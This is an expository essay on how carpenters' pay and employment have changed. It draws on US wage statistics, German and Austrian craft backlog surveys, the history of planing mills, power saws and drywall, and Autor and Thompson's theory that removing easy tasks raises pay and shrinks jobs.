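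From 2019 to 2025, employment fell by 13% while pay hardly moved. In the imaginary town of 100 carpenters, pay would stay at $30 with 87 at work only if customers wanted 13 fewer carpenters and 13 carpenters also left. Matching falls in demand and supply would also explain the period from 2000 to 2025, when the number of carpenters fell by 24% and pay was roughly flat. This explanation applies only to full-time employees, though. Some of the missing work may have gone to the self-employed or to specialists such as drywall installers.

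### The decline before 2000

The flat period followed a much larger fall in pay. After inflation, construction workers' pay fell 17%, from $22.13 an hour in 1973 to $18.29 in 2006 (in 2006 dollars), according to *Wages and Labor Costs in Construction and Other Industries* (2007), part of a collection of charts in eLCOSH, an American online library on construction safety. Over the same years the average for all industries rose from $17.30 to $18.97, so construction workers went from earning 28% more than the average to earning 4% less. The construction figures cover all workers in the industry, including labourers, and don't separate out carpenters.

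The Chicago Fed's *Understanding the (Relative) Rise and Fall of Construction Wages* (2000) gives a second series, which shows the same direction but a different level. It compares construction workers with production workers in private industry, a group that leaves out most managers and professionals. Construction workers earned about 45% more than this group's average in the early 1970s, 15% more in 1995 and 17% more in 2000. Whether construction still pays well therefore depends on the comparison. This series is more relevant to a young person choosing between a building site and a warehouse, and the first is more relevant to one choosing between a building site and university.

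From the early 1970s to 2000, construction pay fell by about 19% relative to other production workers' pay. One of the many reasons the Chicago Fed gives is that more women, who earned less than men, entered the trades. By its figures, women's share of construction workers rose from 5.6% in 1972 to 9.9% in 1999, when women in the construction trades earned a median of $423 a week and men $571. At those pay levels, the increase in women's share lowers average pay by only about 1%.

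The decline of the unions explains far more of the fall in relative pay. Over 40% of building-trades workers belonged to a union in 1972, and 19.1% of construction workers did in 1999. Union members earned at least 50% more than other construction workers. If that gap had always been 50%, the fall in membership would have lowered average pay by about 9%, nearly half of the relative decline. This estimate is probably too high, because union members also tended to live in expensive cities and unions were shrinking in other industries too.

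The rest of the list includes simpler building methods, faster growth in the low-wage South, and immigration. It also includes two changes that carpenters might welcome. Injuries and illnesses in construction fell from 16.2 per 100 full-time workers in 1979 to 8.8 in 1998, a steeper fall than in private industry as a whole, and better equipment meant fewer weeks without work in winter. Part of the old premium compensated for danger and for being out of work in bad weather, so losing that part is not a loss of pay for skill.

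In 2000 builders across the United States complained of labour shortages, and the gap between construction unemployment and general unemployment had recently been the narrowest in three decades. Yet four years of boom had raised construction workers' relative pay by only about two percentage points. The Chicago Fed doubted this gain would last, because it expected simpler methods to keep pushing wages down. This was one of the more accurate forecasts about the building trades, at least on pay, as carpenters' real pay fell between 2000 and 2006 even though builders were hiring fast.

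### Pay at the top of the trade

Pay at the top of the trade, used here to judge how experts have fared, was lower relative to the median in May 2025 than in May 2006. In 2025 a carpenter at the 90th percentile, who earns more than 90% of carpenters, made $48.03 an hour, 1.65 times the median of $29.12, according to O\*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. In 2006 the ratio was 1.73, based on figures in the 2008–09 edition of the government profile of carpenters.

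| Position in the pay ranking | May 2006 | The same in May 2025 prices | May 2025 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $10.87 | $17.26 | $19.43 | +13% |
| 25th percentile | $13.55 | $21.51 | $23.32 | +8% |
| Median | $17.57 | $27.89 | $29.12 | +4% |
| 75th percentile | $23.85 | $37.86 | $36.94 | −2% |
| 90th percentile | $30.45 | $48.34 | $48.03 | −1% |

The gains shrink towards the top and disappear in the upper quarter. Among employed carpenters, there's no sign that demand for experts has grown faster than demand for the rest. If anything, the gains went to beginners and those doing the simplest work.

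The pay premium for expert carpenters could have grown without showing up in these figures, which leave out the self-employed. The best carpenters are probably the most likely to set up on their own, and if more of them did, the 90th percentile among the remaining employees would fall even if skilled carpenters' pay was rising. Firms may also have employed fewer beginners, which would push up wages at the bottom of the distribution even if nobody got a raise.

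Carpenters' pay still varies widely. The top tenth earned at least 65% more than the median in 2025, and differences between industries explain little of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay at $58,790 with foundation and exterior contractors and $63,780 in non-residential building, a difference of about 8%. Pay must therefore differ a lot among carpenters in the same kind of firm, though skill is only one possible cause.

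### Carpenters and the other building trades

A craftsperson's pay relative to a labourer's is a rough measure of what employers pay for the trade's skill. In May 2025 the median pay for construction labourers and helpers was $46,680 a year. The premiums below compare that figure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics medians for the other trades.

| Trade | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Premium over labourers and helpers |
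|---|---|---|
| Lift installers and repairers | $109,910 | 135% |
| Boilermakers | $76,410 | 64% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $63,800 | 37% |
| Electricians | $63,190 | 35% |
| Carpenters | $60,580 | 30% |
| Drywall and ceiling installers | $59,780 | 28% |
| Roofers | $55,440 | 19% |
| Painters | $49,400 | 6% |

Plumbers and electricians earn only 4 or 5% more than carpenters, although Frey and Osborne considered their trades much safer from machines. This small gap gives no support to the idea that carpentry has fallen well behind the other two trades. Painters earn so little more than labourers that their skill seems to add hardly anything to their pay.

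The most surprising figure is for drywall installers, whose median pay is within 2% of carpenters'. They took over a task that general carpenters used to do, and the Bureau lists no formal educational requirement for the job. Splitting a task off from a trade evidently does not always make it low-paid work. Drywall installers may earn this much because people who hang board all day get very fast at it.

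A single year's pay cannot show whether demand for a trade is growing. The high pay of lift mechanics, for instance, could come from a surge in orders for lifts or from a small, well-organised workforce that few newcomers can join. The Bureau's projections are a little more useful, because they put expected growth for carpenters below that for the construction trades as a group. This is partly because builders now buy more ready-made components, which reduces the need for carpenters on new buildings.

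### How long customers wait

The Zentralverband des Deutschen Handwerks (ZDH), the confederation of German craft businesses, regularly publishes firms' average order backlog and how much of their capacity they are using. It separates the structural trades, which include bricklayers, roofers and the carpenters who frame roofs, from the finishing trades, such as joiners, plumbers and electricians.

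| Period | All crafts: weeks booked | Structural trades | Finishing trades | Capacity use, all crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2021 | 9.1 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 82% |
| First quarter 2022 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 80% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 77% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 80% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 9.9 | 75% |
| First quarter 2026 | 8.9 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 75% |

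ZDH's *Konjunkturauftrieb für Handwerksbetriebe* (2021) reports that order backlogs were about a week longer than in the previous autumn, and they reached a record in early 2022. ZDH's *Handwerk mit Gegenwind* (2022) attributes part of the record to shortages of materials, which stopped firms from finishing jobs. A roofer waiting for tiles, for example, can have a longer backlog without having more customers. Since the record, the backlog has shrunk by about a fifth for the crafts as a whole and by about a quarter in both groups of building trades.

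A survey of craft firms in the Rhineland, *Lagebericht* (2010), put the average backlog that spring at 6.3 weeks and capacity use at 73%. In the winter of 2011–12 the backlog was just under 7 weeks in the Düsseldorf chamber district, which *Lagebericht Handwerk* called a high level. The national backlog of 8.9 weeks in early 2026 would have been extraordinary by that standard, yet German craft firms regard 2026 as a poor year. Local conditions may explain part of the difference, but a gap of more than two weeks is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

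The first quarter of 2026 was weak by most measures. In ZDH's *Konjunkturwende vertagt* ("Upturn postponed", 2026), 37% of firms said their order books had shrunk and 18% said they had grown. Many more firms reported falling sales than rising sales. But the backlog in the structural trades was 13.2 weeks, slightly longer than the 12.9 weeks a year earlier.

A backlog can lengthen in a weak market because it is a ratio:

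weeks booked = work ordered ÷ work the firm gets through in a week

Customers can wait longer even when demand falls, if the workforce shrinks faster. For example, a firm with ten workers and enough orders to keep one worker busy for 80 weeks has a backlog of eight weeks. If orders fall by a quarter, to 60 weeks of work, and three workers retire, the backlog becomes 60 ÷ 7, or about eight and a half weeks. In early 2026, 19% of German craft firms had cut staff and 10% had added any. Bad weather also held up building that winter, which slows work without reducing orders.

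Firms had nine weeks of work booked on average but were using only three quarters of their capacity. One reason is that much of a builder's order book can't be brought forward, because the customer is waiting for a permit or another trade has to finish first. Firms also differed widely. In the Rhineland survey of 2010, about a quarter were using 60% of their capacity or less, while nearly a fifth were using more than 90%. If three firms have four weeks of work each and a fourth has 24, the average is nine weeks, but a householder who wants the fourth firm will wait nearly six months. Customers can therefore wait a long time for the best firms even when the typical firm is short of work.

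Backlogs are also longer in building than in other crafts because the jobs are bigger and people plan them further ahead. At the end of 2025 they were 12.5 weeks in the structural trades and 3.5 weeks in car repair, according to ZDH's *Handwerk spürt leichte Konjunkturbelebung* (2026). Changes in a trade's backlog are therefore a better guide to demand than its length.

These surveys don't cover wages, but the prices they record can serve as a rough substitute in the demand-or-supply rule. In spring 2010, 24% of the Rhineland firms had cut prices and 15% had raised them, and half said orders or demand had fallen, so demand had clearly dropped. In early 2022, 64% of German craft firms had raised prices and 3% had cut them. Order books grew slightly while staff and materials were scarce, so demand was strong and supply was limited.

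In early 2026, orders and staff numbers were both falling, but 43% of firms had raised their prices and only 8% had cut them. Weak demand alone should have made prices fall, as they did in 2010, so something on the supply side must have been pushing them up. Materials and fuel account for some of the increase, and the smaller workforce probably does too. ZDH expected staff numbers to keep falling through 2026 even if business improved, because firms could not replace everyone who retired. The pattern was the same in the structural and the finishing trades. Business had not improved by the third quarter, when the confederation's general secretary said in ZDH's *Handwerkskonjunkturmotor springt nicht an* (2026) that the upswing forecast for the wider economy was passing the crafts by.

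In Austria, the trades that produce investment goods, such as buildings and equipment, had enough orders in the second quarter of 2026 for 12.9 weeks at full capacity, according to the research institute KMU Forschung Austria (2026). Across the Austrian crafts, however, firms that call business bad have outnumbered those that call it good since the third quarter of 2023. The institute also found that plumbing and heating firms had 12.4 weeks of work at the end of 2025, 16.6% less than a year earlier, which implies a backlog of nearly 15 weeks in late 2024. These figures are not directly comparable with the German ones, because the institute measures weeks of work at full capacity and groups the trades differently. In both countries, customers were still waiting about three months for some building trades while many of the firms complained about a lack of business.

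## How mills, power tools and drywall changed carpentry

The American figures on construction pay begin in the early 1970s. By then factories had been making doors and windows for about a century, carpenters cut most of their wood with electric saws, and drywall had replaced plaster in most new houses. Each of these changes reduced the hours needed to build a house, but they affected carpenters' pay and security in different ways.

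### The planing mill

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, house carpenters both made the parts of a house and put them together. Sawmills supplied the boards, but carpenters still made doors, windows, stairs, trim and mantelpieces by hand, according to *With Our Hands*. They also planed the rough boards smooth by hand, which took so long that cheap timber alone could not make woodwork cheap.

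William Woodworth, a carpenter from Poughkeepsie, New York, patented a planing machine in 1828. Tompkins's *A History of the Planing-Mill* describes how it worked. Rollers held a board down and pushed it past a spinning cylinder fitted with knives. At first the rollers couldn't hold the ends of the board, so about six inches at each end came out too thin and the floor layer had to saw them off. Adding a small roller next to the cylinder fixed this. Cutters at the sides shaped a tongue along one edge and a groove along the other in the same pass, so that floorboards locked together.

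When the first machine began running, guards watched the mill day and night for several months because journeymen carpenters, trained men working for wages, wanted to burn it down. Their opposition had faded by 1845. Deibler (1912), in *The Amalgamated Wood Workers' International Union of America*, attributes this to the rapid growth of the woodworking industry, which kept wages from falling much.

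The patent may also have slowed the machine's effect. Its owners licensed only one or two mills in each town, and in New York they fixed the price of planing and grooving a thousand feet of boards at $7, including a $3 royalty. A mill owner could plane his own boards for little more than the royalty, but rival timber merchants paid the full $7. Congress extended the patent by seven years in 1849. Patent owners and licensed mills probably kept much of the saving until the mid-1850s, so builders had less reason to order more woodwork.

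Planing in New York State still grew from 58 mills worth $131,000 in 1850 to a $22 million industry fifty years later. The historian Robert Christie, whose figures *With Our Hands* repeats, compared hand and machine production of doors, blinds, flooring, ceiling boards and stairs between 1848 and 1896, and found that machines cut the cost by 90 to 97%. At 90%, a door that cost $5 to make by hand would cost 50 cents, which no carpenter could match by accepting lower pay.

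Machines took over some kinds of woodwork more slowly than others. In 1872 John Richards, who wrote about the industry's machinery, called the contest between machines and hand labour "an even race". *With Our Hands* applies this remark to woodworking in general, but Deibler quotes it in a discussion of carving machines, along with Richards's estimate that machinery saved at most 15% in furniture making. Flooring and door parts are straight and repetitive, so they probably suited machines much earlier than carved chair legs did.

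Most of the machine operators were young men who belonged to no union. Employers had long seen such machines as a way to do without trained workers. In the 1790s the English engineer Samuel Bentham built planing machines because his brother Jeremy, the philosopher, wanted to put unskilled convicts to work. A century later the Paine Lumber Company in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, employed women and girls in its woodworking factory, and one aim of a strike there in 1898 was allegedly to end this practice. About 1,600 men joined the strike, but the union never regained its influence in the town's mills.

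In 1892, average pay for makers of sashes, doors and blinds ranged from $1.36 to $2.33 a day between towns in New York State. These gaps mattered to mill workers because a door from a low-wage town could undercut one from Brooklyn. But Deibler points out that house carpenters' pay could differ widely between towns without harming the trade in either, since a house in one town doesn't compete with a house in another.

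A dispute in New York City shows how much this protection mattered. In 1890 the city's carpenters campaigned for an eight-hour day and won shorter hours. They asked the cabinetmakers to make the same demand, but the cabinetmakers refused at first, saying that their trade faced far more competition from outside the city. After two years of pressure they went on strike, and both they and their employers lost by it. The two groups had much the same skills, but only the cabinetmakers' work could be done outside the city. Chicago's planing mills also had rivals elsewhere, and their output fell from $17.6 million in 1890 to $7.5 million in 1900, partly because the industry was moving closer to the forests.

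Carpenters on site still needed skills beyond assembly, although Deibler wrote that with doors, blinds and sashes coming from factories, their work had to that extent become that of "an assembler of a house". When Joseph Emanuello applied to join a Massachusetts union local in 1946, its members wanted to know whether he could frame a house and cut stairs and rafters, according to *With Our Hands*. Examiners asked another applicant, James Audley, how to prove that the layout of a foundation was square.

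Cutting rafters shows why assembly could still be difficult. On a roof that rises 8 inches for every 12 inches of horizontal run, each foot of run needs √(12² + 8²), or about 14.4, inches of rafter. A house 24 feet wide has a run of 12 feet on each side, so each rafter is about 14 feet 5 inches long, before the carpenter adds the overhang and allows for the board at the ridge. The carpenter must also cut each end at the correct angle. A planing mill could smooth the board, but that didn't make the rafter easier to measure or cut.

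### Winter work and broken employment

Carpenters still earned high wages after the mills arrived, but they did not have steady work. In Essex County, Massachusetts, in 1875, the average carpenter worked slightly more than seven months. Even so, he earned 41% more that year than a factory worker and 49% more than a common labourer. If the factory workers had work all year, carpenters earned more than twice as much per month worked.

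Carpenters had idle months before the mills. In 1832, Boston carpenters complained that they lost a third of the year's work to bad weather. In cold weather, masters in the towns had moved into their shops, where they could make doors and sashes. When factories took over that work, carpenters lost winter work as well as a set of skills. This probably made the trade more dependent on the weather, though the figures don't show how many weeks of work carpenters lost.

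J. W. Brown, a Connecticut carpenter who looked back on the trade around 1900, wrote that an employer used to send a cart for a new man's tool chest and felt obliged to find him something to do in the shop when it rained. By 1900 the carpenter arrived with a few tools on his back, laid a floor or nailed up factory-made trim for a few weeks, and moved on. *With Our Hands* adds that a man who might once have stayed with one master for twenty or thirty years might by then have had that many employers in a single year.

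Brown was probably too gloomy about the tools. Emanuello recalled that carpenters tried to own every tool they could get, and men of his generation still took their tool chests to the site. Brown's account of carpenters' insecurity is more convincing, but he was comparing them with carpenters of the past. Building workers still did well compared with other workers. They mainly used hand tools even in the late nineteenth century, and Mendel, in *Craft Labour and the Development of Trade Unionism*, notes that they claimed higher pay, shorter days and more job security than most manual workers.

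### Green hands and the carpenters' union

Subcontracting, as well as machinery, cost carpenters steady jobs. After the Civil War many new contractors were investors or local politicians who knew too little about building to supervise it. They handed the work to a "lumper", who took on a whole job at a fixed price and sold parts of it to others, who might divide it again. Everyone in the chain needed a profit, so the people at the end had to work fast. John Bicknell, secretary of a council of building unions in Boston, estimated that employers expected a man to do twice as much as before.

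Factory-made parts made it easier to divide the work this way. A carpenter who made a door and then hung it needed the skills for both, but a man who only nailed up ready-made trim could learn his part quickly. Contractors could hire such newcomers, whom carpenters called green hands, to do one simple part of the trade, pay them by the piece and never teach them the rest. Soon after the war a carpenter told the Massachusetts labour bureau that the all-round trade had split into framing, finishing, stair building, and the making of sashes, blinds and doors.

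These changes deskilled carpentry, though its hardest parts were no easier than before. Inexperienced workers took the simple jobs that beginners had once practised on and that experienced carpenters had done for wages between harder jobs. Carpenters who could cut a staircase still had a scarce skill, but they had less other work to fill the week.

In 1881, carpenters from several cities founded the national union now called the United Brotherhood of Carpenters. According to the union's *Technology, Tools and Training*, the founding delegates called for shorter hours to limit employers' use of machinery to push down skilled pay. They reasoned that if each man worked fewer hours, the same amount of building would need more men, and fewer would be idle and willing to work for less. Peter J. McGuire, the union's first general secretary, also attacked piecework and the lack of proper training,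 and favoured a union-run apprenticeship system.

The union grew from 5,780 members in the mid-1880s to about 28,400 in 1888. In 1912 its convention recommended a four-year apprenticeship, and its local councils limited the number of apprentices. New York allowed one for every ten trained carpenters, and San Francisco allowed about twice as many. At New York's ratio, a group of 100 carpenters would have two or three apprentices finishing each year, barely enough to replace people who retire after 40 years. These rules protected training, but they also kept carpenters scarce, so union members' high pay was not purely a reward for skill.

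The union also tried to organise the people who had taken the carpenters' old work. In its early years it made no claim to factory workers, but by 1890 it had 21 local branches made up entirely of planing-mill workers. In 1894 it agreed to leave most mill workers to a separate union, and in 1898 it dropped such agreements. The long quarrel that followed did little to reconnect the work of making doors with that of hanging them, and Deibler thought it had cost both sides members and was due in large part to their leaders' ambitions.

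### Power saws on the building site

After the mills, site carpentry changed slowly for two or three generations. Power tools were heavy and expensive and were used mostly on large projects. Bob Jubenville, who worked on a bridge over the Connecticut River in 1936, remembered a petrol-driven table saw whose starting handle kicked back and broke a man's wrist. Portable electric saws and drills spread only after the Second World War, along with guns that drove fasteners with an explosive charge.

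Mark Erlich interviewed retired carpenters about these tools for *With Our Hands* in the 1980s. Many remembered how frightened the older men had been. The Depression was recent, and they expected faster sawing to mean fewer jobs. One man threw a circular saw off a roof and said he would cut by hand. Oscar Pratt recalled that carpenters couldn't refuse the new tools, although they could see that these would "knock the heck out of the trade". The men also feared injury because the early saws had poor guards, and one carpenter watched a workmate almost cut his leg off.

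Their later opinions were mixed. Ernest Landry got used to electric saws, planes and drills and came to think they did better work than hand tools. Robert Thomas liked them because they took much of the hard labour out of the job. But more than thirty years later, Leo Coulombe still thought the circular saw had taken work away from many people, though he admitted it made cutting easier. The interviews aren't enough to settle who was right about jobs, because Erlich mostly talked to people who had stayed in carpentry until they retired and would have missed anyone who left because of the saw.

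The power saw displaced much less of carpenters' work than the mill did, because carpenters used the saw themselves. If cutting takes 20 of the 100 hours needed to frame a small house, and a power saw does it in a quarter of the time, the job still takes 85 hours. Even a saw that cut instantly would leave 80 hours of measuring, lifting, fitting and nailing, which the saw complemented.

The unions soon also worried that contractors might expect carpenters to buy the saws, and that jobs would then go to the men who could afford them. In 1932 the union's council in Springfield, Massachusetts, proposed fining members $25 if they supplied electric tools to a contractor. By the time the tools were common, union rules required employers to provide them, along with long ladders and levels over 30 inches.

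In 1964, a contractor in Chicopee, Massachusetts, complained that the carpenter Donat Charpentier was too slow compared with another, Philador Lemay. The union found that Lemay was using his own truck, electric saw and four-foot level on the job, and fined him $25. Its rule against supplying such equipment was meant to stop carpenters from competing by spending their own wages on it, which would have mostly benefited employers.

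Pratt's forecast for the trade looks wrong for the next 25 years. The United Brotherhood of Carpenters says it trained 30,000 to 40,000 apprentices a year for twenty years from 1945, while power tools were spreading. Construction workers were also still well paid compared with other production workers in the early 1970s, so carpenters had not become cheap labour, though the union and the building boom probably had more to do with that than power saws did.

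### Sheets in place of boards and plaster

New materials changed the trade more than the saw did. Plywood replaced tongue-and-groove boards in subfloors, in the outer skin of house frames and in moulds for concrete. A 4-by-8-foot sheet covers the same area as eight boards 8 feet long and 6 inches wide, and the carpenter positions only one piece. Planing mills had made their name with those boards, so plywood took work from them as well as from carpenters. Indoors, rubber skirting and plastic door surrounds replaced mouldings that carpenters had built up on site from several pieces of wood.

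Walls changed most. In the 1930s, interior walls usually had a plaster finish, which took two trades to make. Carpenters spent about a week nailing thin strips of wood, called lath, across the studs of a house to hold the wet plaster, and plasterers spent another week applying the base and finish coats. Angelo DeCarlo, who worked on dozens of houses in Boston in the 1920s and 1930s, remembered two weeks per home as normal.

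Drywall, also known by the brand name Sheetrock, is a layer of gypsum between two sheets of paper. Workers fix the panels to the studs and cover the joints with a few thin coats of filler, and the wall is ready to paint within days. In 1956 William Haber and Harold Levinson estimated that 95% of new houses in the 1930s had plastered walls, and that by 1952 between 50 and 60% used drywall. By the 1980s plaster was used mainly in restoration and special jobs.

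Plasterers lost almost all their work on new walls to drywall, along with a skill that took years to learn. Carpenters lost the week of nailing lath but could have taken on hanging the panels, which counted as a branch of their trade. Most older carpenters in Massachusetts didn't want the work. A panel weighs between 50 and 100 pounds, and contractors could easily set quotas because the sheets came in standard sizes. Landry turned down a job when the foreman expected him to hang 60 sheets a day, which meant lifting between one and a half and three tons.

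Teams of French Canadians, often brothers or cousins, took the work instead. At first they came for a few months at a time and went home with their savings. Many later settled in New England. Contractors paid them by the sheet or by the house. By the 1980s, first-generation French-Canadian contractors and workers were putting up much of the drywall in Massachusetts.

Hanging drywall took less training than plastering or finish carpentry. Leo Bernique, who spent much of his career on highly skilled finish work, did both that and drywall in 1983. He loved a careful, demanding job at Suffolk University, but found work on a drywall crew at Boston University tedious and had trouble breathing there. The power tools that Landry praised had improved finish work in those same decades, so two Boston carpenters could have given opposite accounts of how new technology had changed their trade.

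The drywall workers' own skill, however, was speed. After a generation of practice they wasted hardly any movement or material, and Bernique admitted that an all-round carpenter couldn't beat people who did drywall all year. The fastest took home well over $1,000 a week in the early 1980s, roughly $3,000 in 2025 prices. This supports the idea that practice explains why drywall installers' median pay is now so close to carpenters'. Speed depends more on a young, strong body than a stair builder's skills do, so these earnings may not have lasted a whole career.

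Carpenters who refused drywall work also lost some framing work, which they had not expected. Metal studs replaced wooden ones in the partition walls of commercial buildings, and drywall crews put up the studs as well as the sheets. Barney Walsh, who represented a Boston local of the carpenters' union, estimated in the 1980s that drywall made up a third of all the work in his area.

### Specialists inside the trade

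Drywall was the largest of several specialities that split off from carpentry after the war. Pratt had learned the trade "from the footings to the last piece of finish", but Thomas remembered that by the 1960s one man might set door frames while another put in cabinets, hung ceilings or laid floors. Contractors grew reluctant to hire anyone slower than a specialist, so an all-round carpenter could lose work he could easily do. The lumpers had divided the trade in a similar way a century earlier, but the specialists of the 1960s were more than beginners, and some earned more than the carpenters they replaced.

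Specialisation also gave some workers the steady employment that carpenters had lacked. Ceilings, floors and drywall are indoor jobs, so in good times a specialist could work 52 weeks a year. These workers depended less on the union to find them work and more on one contractor who paid by the piece. Union rules banned piecework, but many contractors got round the ban by issuing one cheque at the hourly union rate and another as a "bonus", and the fastest workers had little reason to report it.

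The rest of the trade remained insecure, mostly for reasons that had little to do with drywall. In a Harvard study of 35 general contractors in Boston in 1960, only three, all small firms, gave steady work to at least a quarter of the people they employed during the year. Firms that hired at least 100 workers a year gave year-round jobs to fewer than 6% of them. The study also found that local firms often kept men on through slack periods, while national contractors hired and fired strictly as needed. National firms were replacing local ones in these years, so a carpenter who avoided drywall altogether could still lose steady work.

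## Why losing some tasks can raise a craftsperson's pay

Planing mills and power saws took different kinds of work away from carpenters. The mills made doors and stairs, which few people could make by hand, while the saw sped up cutting, which almost anyone on a site could learn. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson built a theory on this difference and tested it on four decades of American jobs. They use "expertise" to mean knowledge or skill that a task requires and few workers have.

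### The hardest task left in the job

Their model ranks all tasks by difficulty on one scale. At the bottom are generic tasks, such as packing light boxes, that any adult can do without training. Anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, so a single number sums up what a worker can do:

a worker can do a task if the worker's expertise ≥ the task's difficulty

An occupation bundles tasks of different difficulty, and each person in it must do every task that machines don't. Only the hardest of those tasks determines who can enter:

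a worker qualifies if the worker's expertise ≥ the difficulty of the hardest task left to people

Everyone who qualifies for an occupation is equally productive in it, and people take the best-paid occupation open to them. People with more expertise than a job requires therefore work in harder, better-paid jobs.

When a machine takes over a task, workers spread their hours over the rest. In a job of twelve equal tasks, losing three gives each of the other nine a third more time. But part of the income now goes to whoever owns the machine, and the price of the product may fall. The model's rule for pay combines these effects:

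pay per worker = (1 − machines' share of the tasks) × price × output per worker

With three of the twelve tasks gone, the first term falls from 1 to 0.75, so pay rises only if price times output per worker grows by more than a third. Autor and Thompson assume that machines are productive enough, and customers responsive enough to lower prices, for pay to rise in every occupation that still has an expert task. Finding out how often this happens outside the model requires data.

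Pay falls instead when machines take over an occupation's hardest task. People who previously could not have entered the occupation now qualify, and pay drops to what they could earn elsewhere. In the formal model, machines take over the easiest tasks first, so an occupation's pay rises until they reach its last expert task and then falls abruptly. Autor and Thompson note that the model could also let machines take over tasks in any order.

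Autor and Thompson also argue that losing easy tasks shrinks an occupation, because fewer people can do what remains. Their formal model doesn't quite produce this result. Anyone who can do the hardest task today could also do it before the machine arrived, so the number of qualified people stays the same. In the model, employment in such an occupation holds steady and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. The mismatch arises because the theory uses the hardest task, while the data record the average difficulty of all tasks, a substitution they acknowledge. Employment could still plausibly fall in a trade such as carpentry, because many people have worked as carpenters without being able to do the hardest parts of the job. A machine that takes over the easy parts leaves them with little work they can do.

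### One carpenter's week

Two equally useful machines can have opposite effects on pay, as in this invented example. A carpenter works 40 hours a week at $30 an hour in a town with 1,000 working adults. Difficulty is scored from 0 to 10.

| Task | Hours a week | Difficulty | Adults in the town who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 6 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Sawing | 10 | 2 | 600 |
| Fitting | 14 | 6 | 300 |
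| Layout | 10 | 8 | 100 |

One machine could do all the sawing, and another could do all the layout, marking every cut and position from the drawings. Each would save ten hours.

| | No machine | Machine does the sawing | Machine does the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours for the work that used to take 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Hardest task left | Layout | Layout | Fitting |
| Average difficulty of the tasks left | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
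| Adults who can do the whole job | 100 | 100 | 300 |

With the sawing machine, each carpenter gets a third more done in a week and faces no new competitors. If the price of carpentry falls by 10%, weekly takings rise from $1,200 to $1,440, which leaves the carpenter 15% better off after paying $60 a week for the machine. A larger fall in price could wipe out the gain, and how far the price falls depends on how much extra work customers buy. A helper who could only carry and saw loses the sawing, which was the better half of the job.

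The layout machine saves just as much time, but it lets 200 more people do the whole job. If they earn $20 an hour elsewhere, they have a reason to switch as long as carpentry pays more, and each arrival pushes pay down. If pay settles at $24, the original carpenters, who spent years learning layout, lose $6 an hour, the newcomers gain $4, and householders find a carpenter more easily.

The same task can be easy for one occupation and hard for another. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*, a later essay for general readers, gives the example of proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor and a central skill for an editorial assistant. On a nineteenth-century building site, sawing a straight line might have been a novice's best skill and a stair builder's most basic one. A mechanical saw could therefore raise the stair builder's pay and lower the novice's.

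### Two kinds of clerk

The essay opens with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose jobs both looked doomed when computers arrived. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, and inventory clerks checked stock and worked out prices. Software took over much of the routine work in both jobs.

| Occupation | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 (same prices) | Change | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change |
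|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more. Autor and Thompson attribute the change to which tasks were automated. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with the difficult reconciliations. Stock systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing that needed training, leaving inventory clerks with counting and shelving.

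This comparison fits the theory, but other factors mattered too. Online retailers built huge warehouses over the same period, so demand must have caused some of the growth in the number of inventory clerks. The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping, however cheap it became.

Even if the theory explains both cases, it gives no reason to expect machines to bring both higher pay and more jobs. Inventory clerks gained jobs but not higher pay. Accounting clerks each earned much more, but their numbers fell so far that their combined pay was roughly 5% lower in 2018 than in 1980. If the theory holds for carpentry, taking away the easy work should leave fewer, better-paid carpenters.

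### Scoring expertise by vocabulary

Two occupations are weak evidence for the theory, so Autor and Thompson tested it on 303. They compared the tasks that the US government listed for each occupation in 1977 with the tasks in O\*NET in 2018. The wording of the two lists rarely matches, so they used a language model to turn each task into a series of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in the 2018 list, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in the 1977 list.

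They scored the difficulty of each task by its vocabulary. Specialists tend to use rare words that belong to one subject, such as "conduit" in a description of electricians' work. The score for a word is:

word score = 100 − 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

U is the number of times the word appears per million words of school reading, adjusted for how widely it is spread across subjects. "Luminance", at about 0.1 per million, scores 69.5, while "color", which is roughly a thousand times more common, scores 39. Averaging the word scores gives a score for each task, and averaging the task scores gives a score for the occupation. Autor and Thompson then rescaled the scores so that the average worker's occupation in 1980 was at zero and one unit was one standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ.

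By 2018, for example, file clerks no longer punched data onto cards, and about 13% of their 1977 tasks had gone. Those tasks had an average expertise score of −1.55, against 0.22 for the job as a whole, so losing them raised the job's score by 0.23.

Across all the occupations, changes in expertise and in the number of tasks had quite different effects. Each estimate below is for change over a decade, relative to other occupations, with the other factor held constant.

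| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

The first row supports the theory. But it also implies that when a job becomes more expert, total pay in the occupation falls by about 3%, because the drop in the number of workers outweighs the rise in pay per worker. The second row reflects the older, simpler idea that an occupation with more to do needs more people and pays them more.

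The evidence on pay is reasonably good, though changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations. The evidence on employment is weaker. In their most demanding test, Autor and Thompson estimated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks had disappeared after 1977. These estimates predicted pay well, but they predicted employment only after four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators, were left out.

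The essay also overstates the pay premium for expertise. It gives a premium of 16 to 31% for each standard deviation of expertise, "even after controlling for education levels and occupation categories", but those are the paper's figures without any controls. With both sets of controls, the premium is about 7% in 1980 and 12% in 2018.

### Carpenters in the data

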